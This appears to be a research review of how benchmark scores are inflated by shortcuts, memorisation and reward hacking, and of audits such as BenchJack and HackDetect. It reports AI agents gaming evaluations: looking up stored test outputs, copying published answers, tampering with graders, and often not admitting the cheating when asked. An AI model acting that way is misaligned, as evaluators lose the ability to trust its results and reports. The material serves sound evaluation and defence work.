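In the first run, the two checks gave similar rewards until about step 250. After that, the reward on the original names kept rising, while the reward that the same answers would have earned after renaming levelled off. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale that goes up to 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

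This is stronger evidence than the comparison between finished models, which differ in many ways besides their training, but it comes from only one pair of runs with a small model. The near-zero gap shows only that the second copy didn't learn to rely on names, because a shortcut that passed both checks would also leave no gap.

A model could, for example, describe each eastbound train by its full set of attributes and join the descriptions with "or". This answer still lists the individual trains, but it survives renaming because their attributes stay the same. An evaluator would need to test the answer on new trains to expose the shortcut. Helff and colleagues also tested only one family of tasks, so they leave open whether models behave similarly in mathematics or other kinds of reasoning.

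### Rewording and renumbering problems

A rule can be applied to renamed trains, but the final number in a mathematics problem can't be carried over in the same way. The model has to solve the changed problem from the beginning, so its score can also fall by chance or because the new problem is harder. What a drop means depends partly on what the evaluator changed:

| Change | Effect on the right answer | Possible cause of a drop |
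|---|---|---|
| Names, wording or order of the facts | None | Reliance on familiar phrasing |
| Numbers | New answer, same method | A remembered answer, or weak arithmetic |
| An irrelevant sentence is added | None | A habit of using every number given |
| A condition that the usual method needs | New answer, new method | A remembered method, or a harder problem |
| A condition that the problem needs to be solvable | No answer exists | A habit of always answering |

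The best-known early study used the first three. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates whose names and numbers could vary. They generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models. They also made versions with two extra conditions, which are meant to be harder, and versions with a sentence that looks relevant but isn't. Four of the models show the range of results:

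| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers in a problem usually lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that contamination might explain part of the drop, and hypothesised that the models copied reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

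The evidence from tests that change the names and numbers in problems is weak. A score of 87% on 100 problems has a margin of error of more than six points either side, so a fall of eight points could be partly due to chance. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov raised this kind of objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their own assumptions but accept that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* re-tested 20 open-weight models and found that the drops were often statistically weak and partly due to biases in the dataset.

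The much larger drops caused by adding irrelevant sentences are unlikely to be due to chance. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is still 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Other sentences make the question ambiguous. In one problem, the question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The stored answer includes the donated food, but a careful reader might think the question is about the food that remains. If a model subtracts the donated food, that is weak evidence that it can't reason.

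These models are now old, and newer results are more mixed. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 fixed changes to the text of problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The leading models mostly performed well, but Claude refused many of the altered prompts. A refusal lowers accuracy but doesn't show that the model can't solve the problem, so evaluators should count refusals separately. The open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, partly because some changes disrupted how they split text into units.

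*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), published by a competition's organisers, gives examples of frontier models still losing accuracy on altered olympiad-style problems. Because the examples were selected, they show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

Even a change that preserves the logic can make a problem harder to follow. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites earlier work in which reordering independent facts lowered accuracy on deductive problems by over 30%. A person might also find the facts harder to use in an awkward order. *Brittlebench* (2026) used a model to judge the quality of written reasoning, and the ratings fell when the prompts changed. Higher-rated reasoning also tended to end in the right answer. These results suggest that the changes disrupted the reasoning itself, but they don't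 show that the tested model had used a shortcut on the original problem.

### Lost reasoning or a harder problem?

Confusing a shortcut with extra difficulty is most likely when the change breaks the original method. To deal with this, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, wrote two variants of each of 279 hard problems from MATH. The original method still works on the simple variant but not on the hard one. Both variants stay close to the original wording but have new answers, each checked by a second expert.

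| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The simple variants work as a control because the original method still solves them. MetaMath 13B, a small mathematics model, scored 21.2% on the original problems and 7.5% on the simple variants. The whole drop came from problems in MATH's training set, where its score fell from 32.3% to 7.3%. On problems from the test set, it scored 5.2% on the originals and 7.8% on the simple variants. The model seems to have memorised training problems without learning to solve similar ones.

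The results for o1-mini are harder to interpret. Its score on the simple variants shows that it hadn't just memorised answers, but it scored 16.5 points lower on the hard variants. A model that never took a shortcut would probably lose points too, because Huang and colleagues had asked for hard variants that needed deeper understanding. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that these changes make the problems more complex.

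The wrong answers give some indication of the cause. In one original problem, ten people sit around a table, and the task is to find the probability that three chosen at random are in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a set order, and each must sit next to the previous presenter. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. In 20 attempts at the variant, it answered correctly ten times and made this mistake about three times.

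Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models and attributed eight of o1-mini's (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to this kind of misapplied memory. The samples are small, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that most of the failures had other causes, such as missed cases or algebra mistakes.

In another experiment, which comes closer to separating the two explanations, they showed models the original problem with its solution and then asked them to solve the hard variant. For the large commercial models, this corrected 24% to 40% of the previous errors, but it also turned right answers into wrong ones at a similar rate (18% to 40%). The hard variant was the same with and without the example, so its difficulty can't explain the new errors. Some of those errors may be due to chance, since models often give different answers on a second attempt. Evaluators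 could measure this variation by running the variant twice without the example.

Another useful control would be a new problem that requires the same method as the hard variant but doesn't resemble any familiar problem. If a model solved the new problem but failed the variant, the variant's familiar wording probably caused the failure. If it failed both, it probably lacked the method.

### Giving credit only when every variant is right

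Evaluators can also group the variants of a problem and give credit only if the model answers all of them correctly. If a model has a chance *p* of answering each of four variants correctly and the attempts are independent, it gets credit with probability *p*⁴:

| Chance of a right answer on each variant | All four right | At least three right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.4% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 65.6% | 94.8% |
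| 95% | 81.5% | 98.6% |

If a model earns credit only by answering all four versions of a problem correctly, a guesser who is right 25% of the time scores almost zero. A model that has memorised only the original answer also earns nothing, provided the variants have different answers. However, a solver who is right 95% of the time on single problems scores only 81%, so a low score can come from occasional slips instead of missing ability. The rule also widens gaps, so that solvers five points apart on single problems end up 16 points apart. Accepting three right answers out of four is a reasonable compromise, since it still denies the guesser credit for about 95% of groups and rarely penalises the good solver.

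In practice, a model's results on related problems are rarely independent. Suppose a benchmark has groups of four related problems, and the all-correct score is the share of groups in which a model solves all four. Two models both average 60% on single problems. The first solves every problem in 60% of the groups and none in the rest, so its all-correct score is also 60%. The second has an independent 60% chance of solving each problem, so its all-correct score is about 13%. Publishing the average alongside the all-correct score shows how consistent a model is, which neither number shows by itself.

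Errors in the answer key also matter more. If 2% of the variants have a wrong stored answer, about 8% of the groups of four contain at least one, and a perfect solver fails those groups. Some problems also can't be turned into templates. *VAR-MATH* (2025) converted 86 of 100 competition questions into templates and made 439 variants from them. Testing about five variants per question takes roughly five times as much computing, and leaving out the other 14 questions may change what the test measures.

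A shortcut that works on every variant still earns full credit. For example, the model that searched for six consecutive primes could run the same search on a different product. Huang and colleagues banned code in their experiments because a simple search program can solve many of the problems. A high all-correct score is good evidence against luck and memorised answers, but it doesn't prove that the model derived its answers.

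### Hidden tests for code

In programming, evaluators can keep the task fixed and test the finished program in new situations. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this for 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests check these features in combination.

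One task is a database that answers queries in the language SQL. The visible tests check separately whether it can join two tables, group rows and filter groups. A hidden test may require all three in one query. The measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

In one attempt, an agent built a database with a separate piece of code for each feature. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points. For example, the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. The Claude Code agent had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 points with each of three search strategies for managing its repeated attempts.

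The most extreme case involved a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. The submitted program looked up stored outputs for the visible tests instead of translating code. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search strategy discarded it because the lookup program scored higher on the visible tests.

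Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap", but found that such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the features didn't work together or failed in unusual cases. The name is too strong for those failures, because an honest programmer can write a database with the same faults. A gap can also appear without any attempt to game the tests because combined tests are harder to pass. If each of three features works in 95% of situations and their faults are independent, a query that needs all three works only 86% of the time.

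The researchers made some of the combined tests visible to the agent, which helps separate these causes. On the SQL task, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do much of the work once it could see tests for it. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. They conclude that some combinations are difficult to build.

The gap tends to be larger for bigger programs. Its 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. Program size explains only part of the variation (an *R*² of 0.21). A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so readers need both pass rates to interpret a small gap.

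Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. In an earlier study by the same team, included in the paper's appendix, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. In 73.8% of cases, the program ran faster by itself but didn't speed up the larger job that used it. Some of those improvements may have been real but too small to matter in the larger job.

Hidden tests can also reveal a requirement that the developers' own tests missed. Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision using a public suite of over 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It passed over 97% of the tests on valid programs that combined several features. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs, which the compiler accepted instead of reporting an error. These failures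 are real faults, but the public suite had never tested for them, and they don't suggest that anyone gamed the tests. The same hidden tests would be fair to an agent working from a specification only if the specification made clear that invalid programs must be rejected.

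## Agent tests that leave answers or graders within reach

Hidden tests reveal a shortcut only if the agent can't read them or change their results. That is hard to guarantee when the agent can open files, browse the web and run code, sometimes on the same machine as the grader. Shao and colleagues argue that any such action that can raise the score is in effect part of the task.

In security engineering, a trust boundary separates what an outsider can influence from what the rest of the system relies on. An agent test should have such a boundary between everything the agent can modify and the grader. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang and colleagues at Berkeley sorted past cases of reward hacking into eight classes of flaw, then built an auditing program called BenchJack to search popular benchmarks for those flaws.

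### Eight classes of flaw

| Flaw class | What is exposed | Why credit stops showing capability |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share files, a machine or a running program | The agent can change the grading instead of its work |
| Answers shipped with the test | The reference solution is in the agent's files or on the public web | Copying earns the same credit as solving |
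| Remote code execution | The grader runs text or code that the agent submitted | The submission can set its own result |
| Prompt injection | The agent's answer enters a language-model judge's instructions without clear separation | The judge may follow a request for a pass instead of assessing the answer |
| Weak string matching | The comparison with the stored answer is loose | A reply can contain the right words without answering the question |
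| Evaluation logic gaps | The scoring code skips a check or treats an error as a success | Credit depends on reaching the gap |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on logs, test reports or score files that the agent can influence | A false report counts as much as a true one |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require, such as administrator rights | The extra powers make the other flaws easier to use |

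Some of these flaws look alike but need different repairs. Moving the grader to a separate machine fixes an isolation failure, but the grader can still run harmful code from a submission or accept a test report that the agent wrote.

In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the harness applies the agent's patch inside a container (a sealed-off software environment), restores the official test files, and then runs the project's tests there. The grader relies on the container's report of the results, which the patch can still affect.

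Isolation doesn't help if the answers are already public. NetArena, which tests agents on managing computer networks, had 5,000 questions with their answers in its public code repository. Any agent that can reach the repository can look up the answers.

A flaw can also be harmless on its own. Open internet access gives an agent no advantage if nothing online helps with the task, but if the benchmark's answers come from a public dataset, the agent may be able to look them up. Wang and colleagues found that several flaws together often made it simple to get credit on every task.

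### How the audit works

BenchJack directs a coding agent, which was Claude Code in the published experiments. The agent first reads the benchmark's source code to find where a run starts, which code assigns the scores, what environment the tested system works in, and where anything that system writes reaches the grader. It also lists every task so that it can link later findings to the tasks they affect.

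Next, the agent searches for each of the eight classes of flaw. For every suspected flaw, it records the location in the code, the affected tasks and one of four severity levels. Ordinary code-scanning tools speed this up by finding patterns such as a grader that runs submitted text. They are much less useful for mistakes in the scoring logic, which the agent has to find by reading the code.

In the last step, BenchJack checks whether the flaws matter by trying to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. It revises its attempt until the score stops rising. It must run the benchmark through the official procedure, can't alter anything before the run starts, and may use only the information and actions available to a tested model. Wang and colleagues chose this goal because a high score from an agent that solved nothing is easy to verify, unlike a reported flaw.

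The result is the hackable-task ratio:

hackable-task ratio = tasks that give the auditor credit without being done / all tasks

A developer can calculate this before running any model on the test. Monitoring traces for cheating requires runs to examine, and it misses some cases.

### Ten benchmarks

BenchJack found a working way to get undeserved credit on all ten benchmarks. The table gives the ratio at the first audit and after one round of repairs, calculated from the task counts in the paper's appendices.

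| Benchmark | What it tests | Main flaws | First audit | After one repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | Long programming projects | Isolation, untrusted output | 100% | 100% |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | Shipped answers, logic gaps | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | Isolation | 100% | 94.6% |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | Isolation | 89.8% | 89.8% |
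| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | Untrusted output | 100% | 80.0% |
| NetArena | Network management | Remote code execution | 99.4% | 69.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software repair | Isolation, untrusted output | 100% | 23.4% |
| AgentBench | Mixed tasks | Remote code execution | 33.2% | 15.0% |
| OSWorld | Desktop computing | Untrusted output | 100% | 7.9% |
| WebArena | Web navigation | Shipped answers, string matching | 100% | 6.4% |

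Wang and colleagues describe nine of the ten first-audit scores as near-perfect. SkillsBench has the lowest of the nine. The exploit (the working way to get credit) failed on nine of its 88 tasks because of a software installation problem, so those tasks weren't necessarily secure. On the tenth benchmark, AgentBench, the exploit worked on all 300 tasks in one of the database sets and on none of the other 603 tasks.

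The auditor recorded 219 distinct flaws across the benchmarks. Most affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor guide to the share of tasks exposed. In a benchmark of 500 tasks, 20 single-task flaws expose at most 4% of the tasks, while one flaw in the shared grading environment can expose them all. Isolation failures and untrusted output were especially damaging for this reason. At least one of the two was a main flaw in six of the ten benchmarks.

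The figure of 219 is less certain than the ratios because it comes from an AI auditor's own records, and a working exploit confirms only the flaws it uses.

The first-audit ratio for WebArena may also be higher than it would be in normal use. A language model judges some WebArena tasks, and during the audit the program that stood in for the tested model also answered the calls meant for the judge. Running the judge separately would prevent this, though a submitted answer might still sway the judge.

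A ratio also depends on the auditor's skill. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an earlier audit, published in April, in which the same team got credit for 73% of OSWorld. The May paper reports 100%. The two audits may have differed in other ways, but the simplest explanation is that the team found more the second time.

A small sample of tasks can reveal a flaw that affects the whole benchmark but can easily miss flaws that affect only some tasks. BenchJack's lighter version, an add-on to an ordinary coding agent, lets auditors try as few as five to ten tasks when a benchmark is costly to run. If the auditor fails to exploit any of ten randomly chosen tasks, the true share of exploitable tasks could still be as high as 26% (the upper 95% confidence limit). To bring that limit below 5%, the auditor would have to try 59 tasks and fail on all of them.

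### What happened after the repairs

Wang and colleagues gave a second coding agent each benchmark's exploit and list of flaws and had it repair the code. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack often found another exploit when it audited the repaired versions from the beginning. The average ratio across the ten benchmarks fell only from 92% to 59%.

The new audits show that the repairs cut the ratios by more than half only for AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena. Testing each repair against the old exploit alone would have made nearly every benchmark look fixed.

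The researchers continued with those four, alternating audits and repairs for up to three rounds. All four ended below 10%, and WebArena and OSWorld reached zero. The fall from near 100% described in the paper's abstract applies to only three of them, because AgentBench started at 33%.

Zero means that BenchJack found no further route. The attacker and the defender both ran on Claude Code, so they may have overlooked the same things. A stronger or different auditor might still find one.

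### Design rules that made repairs last

Many repairs failed because they relied on something the agent controlled. SkillsBench's repair identified suspicious files by their size, but an agent can choose how large its files are. SWE-bench Verified's repair banned a list of known file types, and the second audit found a way to cheat that needed none of them. On Terminal-Bench, the repair protected the channel that carried test results to the grader. The agent could still tamper with the software that produced those results, because it had administrator rights on the same system.

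Wang and colleagues report that the best predictor of a lasting repair was whether the grader's input came from a separate process, user account or container that the agent didn't control. They argue that without this separation, no change to the grading code can secure the test.

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are useful to compare because both require patches to real software. After one repair, their ratios were 80% and 23%. The repaired version of Pro blocks network access, lets the agent's container write results only to a separate folder, and interprets those results outside the container. It also rejects a run if any line reports that a required test failed, even if another line reports that the same test passed.

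The 23% of tasks that remained exposed all came from projects written in Python. Of the 266 Python tasks, 171 (about 64%) were still exposed, compared with none of the 465 tasks in other languages. Someone comparing agents on Python would therefore underestimate the problem if they relied on a single ratio for the whole benchmark.

The repair to MLE-bench removed the private answers from the agent's container, so the agent could no longer read them there. But the benchmark draws its test questions from public competition data, so an agent with internet access could still match them to their published answers, and the ratio stayed at 98.7%. Benchmark designers therefore also need to check whether an agent could reconstruct the reference answers from other sources. Wang and colleagues conclude that the private test set needs identifiers that can't be matched to the public data.

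They also recommend structured parsing, in which the grader reads specific fields in a fixed format instead of searching free text for signs of success. This makes accidental passes and crude forgeries less likely, but it gives little protection when the agent can write the report itself. For example, the repair to SWE-bench Verified required properly formatted test names, and the next exploit included them.

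Deterministic scoring, which always gives the same output the same score, removes the language-model judge and with it the risk of prompt injection. The evidence that it made repairs last is weaker. SWE-bench Verified already used deterministic scoring but remained 80% exposed, while WebArena reached zero exposure even though its repair kept a language-model judge for some tasks. With only ten benchmarks that differ in several ways, the data can't show how much each rule contributed. The evidence is strongest for isolation, since FrontierSWE, SkillsBench and Terminal-Bench all lacked it and hardly improved.

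This separation is easier to build in at the start than to add later. Hao Wang, who led the work, told Buntz that traditional software projects had a system design stage and that many agent benchmarks skip it.

### The Agent-Eval Checklist

Wang and colleagues turned the eight classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, a set of 30 yes-or-no questions to help developers find these flaws before release. Zhu and colleagues' earlier checklist covers a benchmark's validity more broadly, while this one focuses on what an agent could do to the grading. Its central advice is to ask "what if the agent controlled this?" about every input the scorer reads.

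The grader should run outside the agent's environment, and the agent's files should contain no reference answers or scoring criteria. Developers should make test files read-only, copy the agent's work elsewhere before inspecting it, and confirm that the grading scripts are unchanged. If the agent and the grader have to share an environment, the operating system's permissions should keep them apart. The grader should treat any text the agent submits as data and never run it as code.

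The checklist recommends five precautions for language-model judges. The prompt should clearly mark off the agent's text, the harness should remove anything that resembles an instruction, and the judge should reply in a fixed format. The judge should also assess specific claims or actions instead of a whole trace, and its verdicts should be compared with simple rules where possible.

One of the checklist's five questions on scoring covers tasks on which the agent crashes. Under the checklist, developers should count these tasks in the total, because leaving them out would raise the score of an agent that fails by crashing, even if it crashes mainly on hard tasks. For example, if an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks and crashes on 30, excluding the crashes raises its score from 40% to 57%.

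Another three questions cover gaps in the scoring logic. For one of them, developers run an agent that returns empty answers, as in the τ-bench case, and treat any credit it receives as a flaw. A fair test of impossible tasks needs more than this. OSWorld includes about 30 such tasks, where the right response is to declare failure, so an agent that gives up on everything gets credit for all of them. The first repair required the agent to take some actions before giving up, but not to explain why the task was impossible. The impossible tasks account for all of the 7.9% that remained exposed. A better grader would require an explanation and check it.

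Five questions cover whether the agent has only the permissions each task requires. The final two questions call for an adversarial review of the scoring code and a trial attack on the whole evaluation before release.

The published experiments tested BenchJack, so they don't show how well people do with the checklist alone. Wang and colleagues warn that the eight classes may not cover new kinds of test, because the classes come from known cases of reward hacking in current agent benchmarks.

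### What the ratio leaves out

The hackable-task ratio measures the share of tasks that a determined auditor can hack. BenchJack studies the benchmark's source code in advance and tries repeatedly to raise its score, while a model in an ordinary run may know nothing about the grader and have only one attempt. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some exploits might be hard for models to create, and they don't show that leading models use them in normal evaluations.

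Suppose a system solves 40% of tasks without using such a route, and the tasks it can't solve are as exposed as the rest. On a fully exposed benchmark, if it takes the available route on 2% of the tasks it can't solve, its score rises by 1.2 points. On a benchmark with a ratio of 8%, if it takes the route whenever one exists, its score rises by 4.8 points. The second score is more misleading even though fewer of that benchmark's tasks are exposed. The ratio limits how much the known routes can add to a score, but the actual increase also depends on how often the system takes them.

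In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, and searched online for the answers, according to Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. In one set of BrowseComp results, Anthropic flagged 11 solutions that used an unintended route and reran those problems with the leaks removed. The model still solved eight of them, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

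Agents can also target the grader. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test's scorer worked.

Closing these routes is worthwhile, and Rogero reports broad agreement that reward hacking is less common on tests that are harder to exploit. But it can make a test less realistic. Programmers look up documentation, install packages and read a project's history, so an agent working without a network is doing a different job, and its score supports a narrower claim. As a compromise, the checklist allows only the outside services that a task needs. This can still leave a gap. The MLE-bench developers' harness has to reach commercial language models over the internet,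 so the repair kept the network open, and the same connection gave access to the public competition data.

A repair can also make the grader reject honest work. SWE-bench Verified's repaired harness rejects any patch that changes certain configuration files, although a legitimate fix might need to change one. The problem is clearer in MLE-bench, where the repaired rules require a submission to beat the gold threshold, not just match it, to win a gold medal. In one competition that threshold is a perfect score, so even an honest system that got every answer right would miss gold. Wang and colleagues count the new rule as a success because it denied gold to the exploit in that competition. Developers should run known correct solutions, as well as the old exploits, through a repaired benchmark.

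## Estimating how much of a score came from shortcuts

An audit like BenchJack's shows how many tasks a determined attacker can exploit, but not how much of a published score came from shortcuts. To estimate that, evaluators can read the traces of the runs behind the score, or remove the shortcut and run the system again. They can also set tasks that a system can pass only by taking a shortcut, to see how readily it takes one.

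### Reading traces for evidence

Traces often contain suspicious actions that had no effect on the score. An agent may open a file of hidden answers, for example, and then make no use of it. Shao and colleagues built an audit called HackDetect that avoids counting such runs by looking for a chain of three links:

- **Expose:** The benchmark put information or control within the agent's reach that its designers wanted to withhold, such as a published solution.
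- **Exploit:** The agent used it to get or improve its score.
- **Mislead:** The grader gave credit for the result, so the score overstates the intended capability.

HackDetect analyzes saved runs. It first uses the benchmark's description to establish what the task should test and which resources the agent could use. A filter then picks out possible evidence, deliberately including too much. A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, judges these items one at a time. It can read other parts of the saved run, but it can't run commands or regrade the work. It must cite the exact events, file lines and grader records behind each verdict, and a separate check rejects citations that don't match the saved files.

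A run doesn't count as misleading if the agent copies exposed labels into its answer but earns no credit, or if it edits files outside the permitted set without inflating the score. The one exception to requiring an exploit is when a grader gives full marks to an empty submission, which makes the score misleading even though the agent exploited nothing.

One task in AutoLab, a set of long research and engineering tasks, requires a sorting network, which is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The best design has 60 comparisons and is public. The agent submitted that design, and the grader gave it full credit. The trace contained no sign that the agent had worked the design out, so HackDetect marked the score as misleading.

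Shao and colleagues checked HackDetect's verdicts against human labels on 53 traces from Frontier Science, OpenAI's set of scientific research tasks. Human labelers judged that the agent had copied its solution from the source paper in 38 traces. HackDetect flagged 29 of these, a recall of 0.76. It also flagged two of the 12 genuine derivations, so 29 of its 31 flags were correct, a precision of 0.94. In the other three traces, the agent answered from memory, which Shao and colleagues placed outside the detector's scope.

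The precision is high partly because copying was common in this sample. HackDetect wrongly flagged two of the 12 clean traces (17%). If only 5% of the runs on another benchmark used a shortcut and the detector made errors at the same rates, about four out of five flags would be wrong. The false-flag rate must be much lower on some benchmarks, because HackDetect flagged none of the 820 traces in five other groups. It also matched all 21 human labels on a sample from MLS-Bench, a machine-learning benchmark, including runs in which the agent read a hidden file without using it.

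### What HackDetect found in 2,385 traces

Shao and colleagues ran HackDetect on traces from 15 benchmarks. The share with a confirmed problem ranged from 0% to 67.0%:

| Source of the traces | Traces | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 67.0% |
| AutoLab | 36 | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, preselected as suspicious | 106 | 21.7% |
| Four other benchmarks, preselected as suspicious | 372 | 5.7% to 10.8% |
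| FrontierSWE, NL2Repo-Bench and DeepSWE | 257 | 4.5% to 9.5% |
| MLS-Bench Lite | 139 | 0% |
| The researchers' internal suites | 981 | 0% to 1.0% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the benchmarks, because for five of them the researchers audited only traces that already looked suspicious. The 21.7% for SWE-bench Verified is therefore a share of suspicious runs and probably overstates the share of all runs.

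The Frontier Science figure covers only runs that passed, so its denominator is different again. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6 made 960 attempts, of which 494 passed, and HackDetect flagged 331 of the passes. The pass rate was 51%, but it drops to 17% if the flagged runs count as failures. The two models had similar shares of flagged passes (65.0% and 69.7%), which suggests that the benchmark is the main cause.

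The researchers, some of whom work at Tencent, included their own internal suites, and HackDetect flagged only three of the 981 traces from them. Good design may explain this, since agents can't look up unpublished answers. But outsiders can't inspect the suites, and the researchers acknowledge that the judge's settings and the review policy differed between batches. The public MLS-Bench Lite had no flagged traces, so low rates aren't limited to internal suites.

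A result of 0% can also mean that the detector missed shortcuts. Shao and colleagues built a few test cases in which the submitted code looked ordinary. In one, the program that generated the data listed its variables in an order that revealed which ones caused which, and an agent that used the order raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639. An auditor reading the code would have had to know how the data was generated to find anything suspicious. The researchers conclude that copied answers are common and fairly easy to detect, while shortcuts like this one are rarer and harder to detect.

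### Counting attempts in cybersecurity tests

Estimates also depend on what auditors count as cheating. Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice system and find hidden text called a flag. NIST's review of its own agent evaluations found cheating in about 0.3% of Cybench logs, and another audit found it in 3.4% of successful runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures and reports a much higher one of its own, 37.1% of passes.

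Researchers at the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 Cybench exercises of medium difficulty. Each model did the exercises under three conditions: with no instruction about cheating, with a standard instruction to solve the exercise legitimately, and with a severe instruction that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. A language model then read every trace, a program searched for patterns it might have missed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

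| Instruction | Pass rate | Passes without cheating | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 26.1% | 33.0% |
| Standard | 42.2% | 36.0% | 18.6% |
| Severe | 36.6% | 34.4% | 8.5% |

Part of the difference from earlier audits comes from the definition of cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues count any attempt to find a published solution, so a model that searched, found nothing useful and then solved the exercise by itself gets a "cheated pass". HackDetect would require evidence that the search had contributed to the credited answer. The earlier audits may also have included runs with instructions that already discouraged cheating.

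Cheating probably added less to the average score than the 15 points the first row suggests. The other two rows show that clean passes rose by eight to ten points when the researchers told the models not to cheat, so the models could have solved many of the exercises without cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 had eight clean passes out of 23 without an instruction and 20 with the standard one. Each model attempted each exercise only once per condition, and the researchers warn that a difference of up to four exercises may be due to chance, but the difference for Claude Opus 4.8 was 12.

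Models don't reliably admit to cheating when asked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five leading models 475 cybersecurity test runs each. The models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of the runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time and often presented it as permitted. Their written reasoning didn't reliably reveal the cheating either. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some models wrote almost nothing about the step where they tried to cheat.

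AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may have missed cases. The rates also measure attempts, so they don't show how much any score rose. According to the National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They “Cheat”*, AISI says that, as far as it knows, none of its reported results include undetected cheating.

### Rerunning without the shortcut

A trace can show that an agent used a shortcut, but not whether it would have succeeded without one. For that, evaluators need a comparison score. Shao and colleagues define the "Mislead gap" as

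*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended)

where the first score comes from the shortcut and the second from the same task without it. This is score inflation measured on a single case. The second score may come from a rerun after a repair, from grading the same work again with a corrected grader, or from a comparable run that had no access to the shortcut. HackDetect's judge never estimates it, and when no defensible comparison exists, the audit reports no gap.

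Only five cases had such a comparison:

| Case | Source of the undeserved credit | *G* |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | Full marks for an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench, first case | A loophole in the grading | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench, second case | Feedback that revealed the target | 0.835 |
| Test case on cause and effect | Variables listed in a revealing order | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science subset | Solutions in published papers | 0.447 |

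These gaps average 0.75, but that average doesn't describe any benchmark, because the researchers measured gaps where they had already confirmed a problem. They built one of the five cases themselves, and two come from problems that EdgeBench's developers found while constructing their benchmark. A gap's effect on a benchmark's score also depends on how many tasks have it. A *G* of 1.00 on one task in a hundred adds one point to the score, while a *G* of 0.447 on half the tasks adds 22.

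The Frontier Science gap of 0.447 is also less certain than the others. It equals the difference between the average score of traces that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and the average score of the remaining traces (0.403), although Shao and colleagues describe it as a comparison with runs on the same tasks without the paper. If the agents found papers more often for easier problems, some of the gap comes from the problems being easier rather than from copying.

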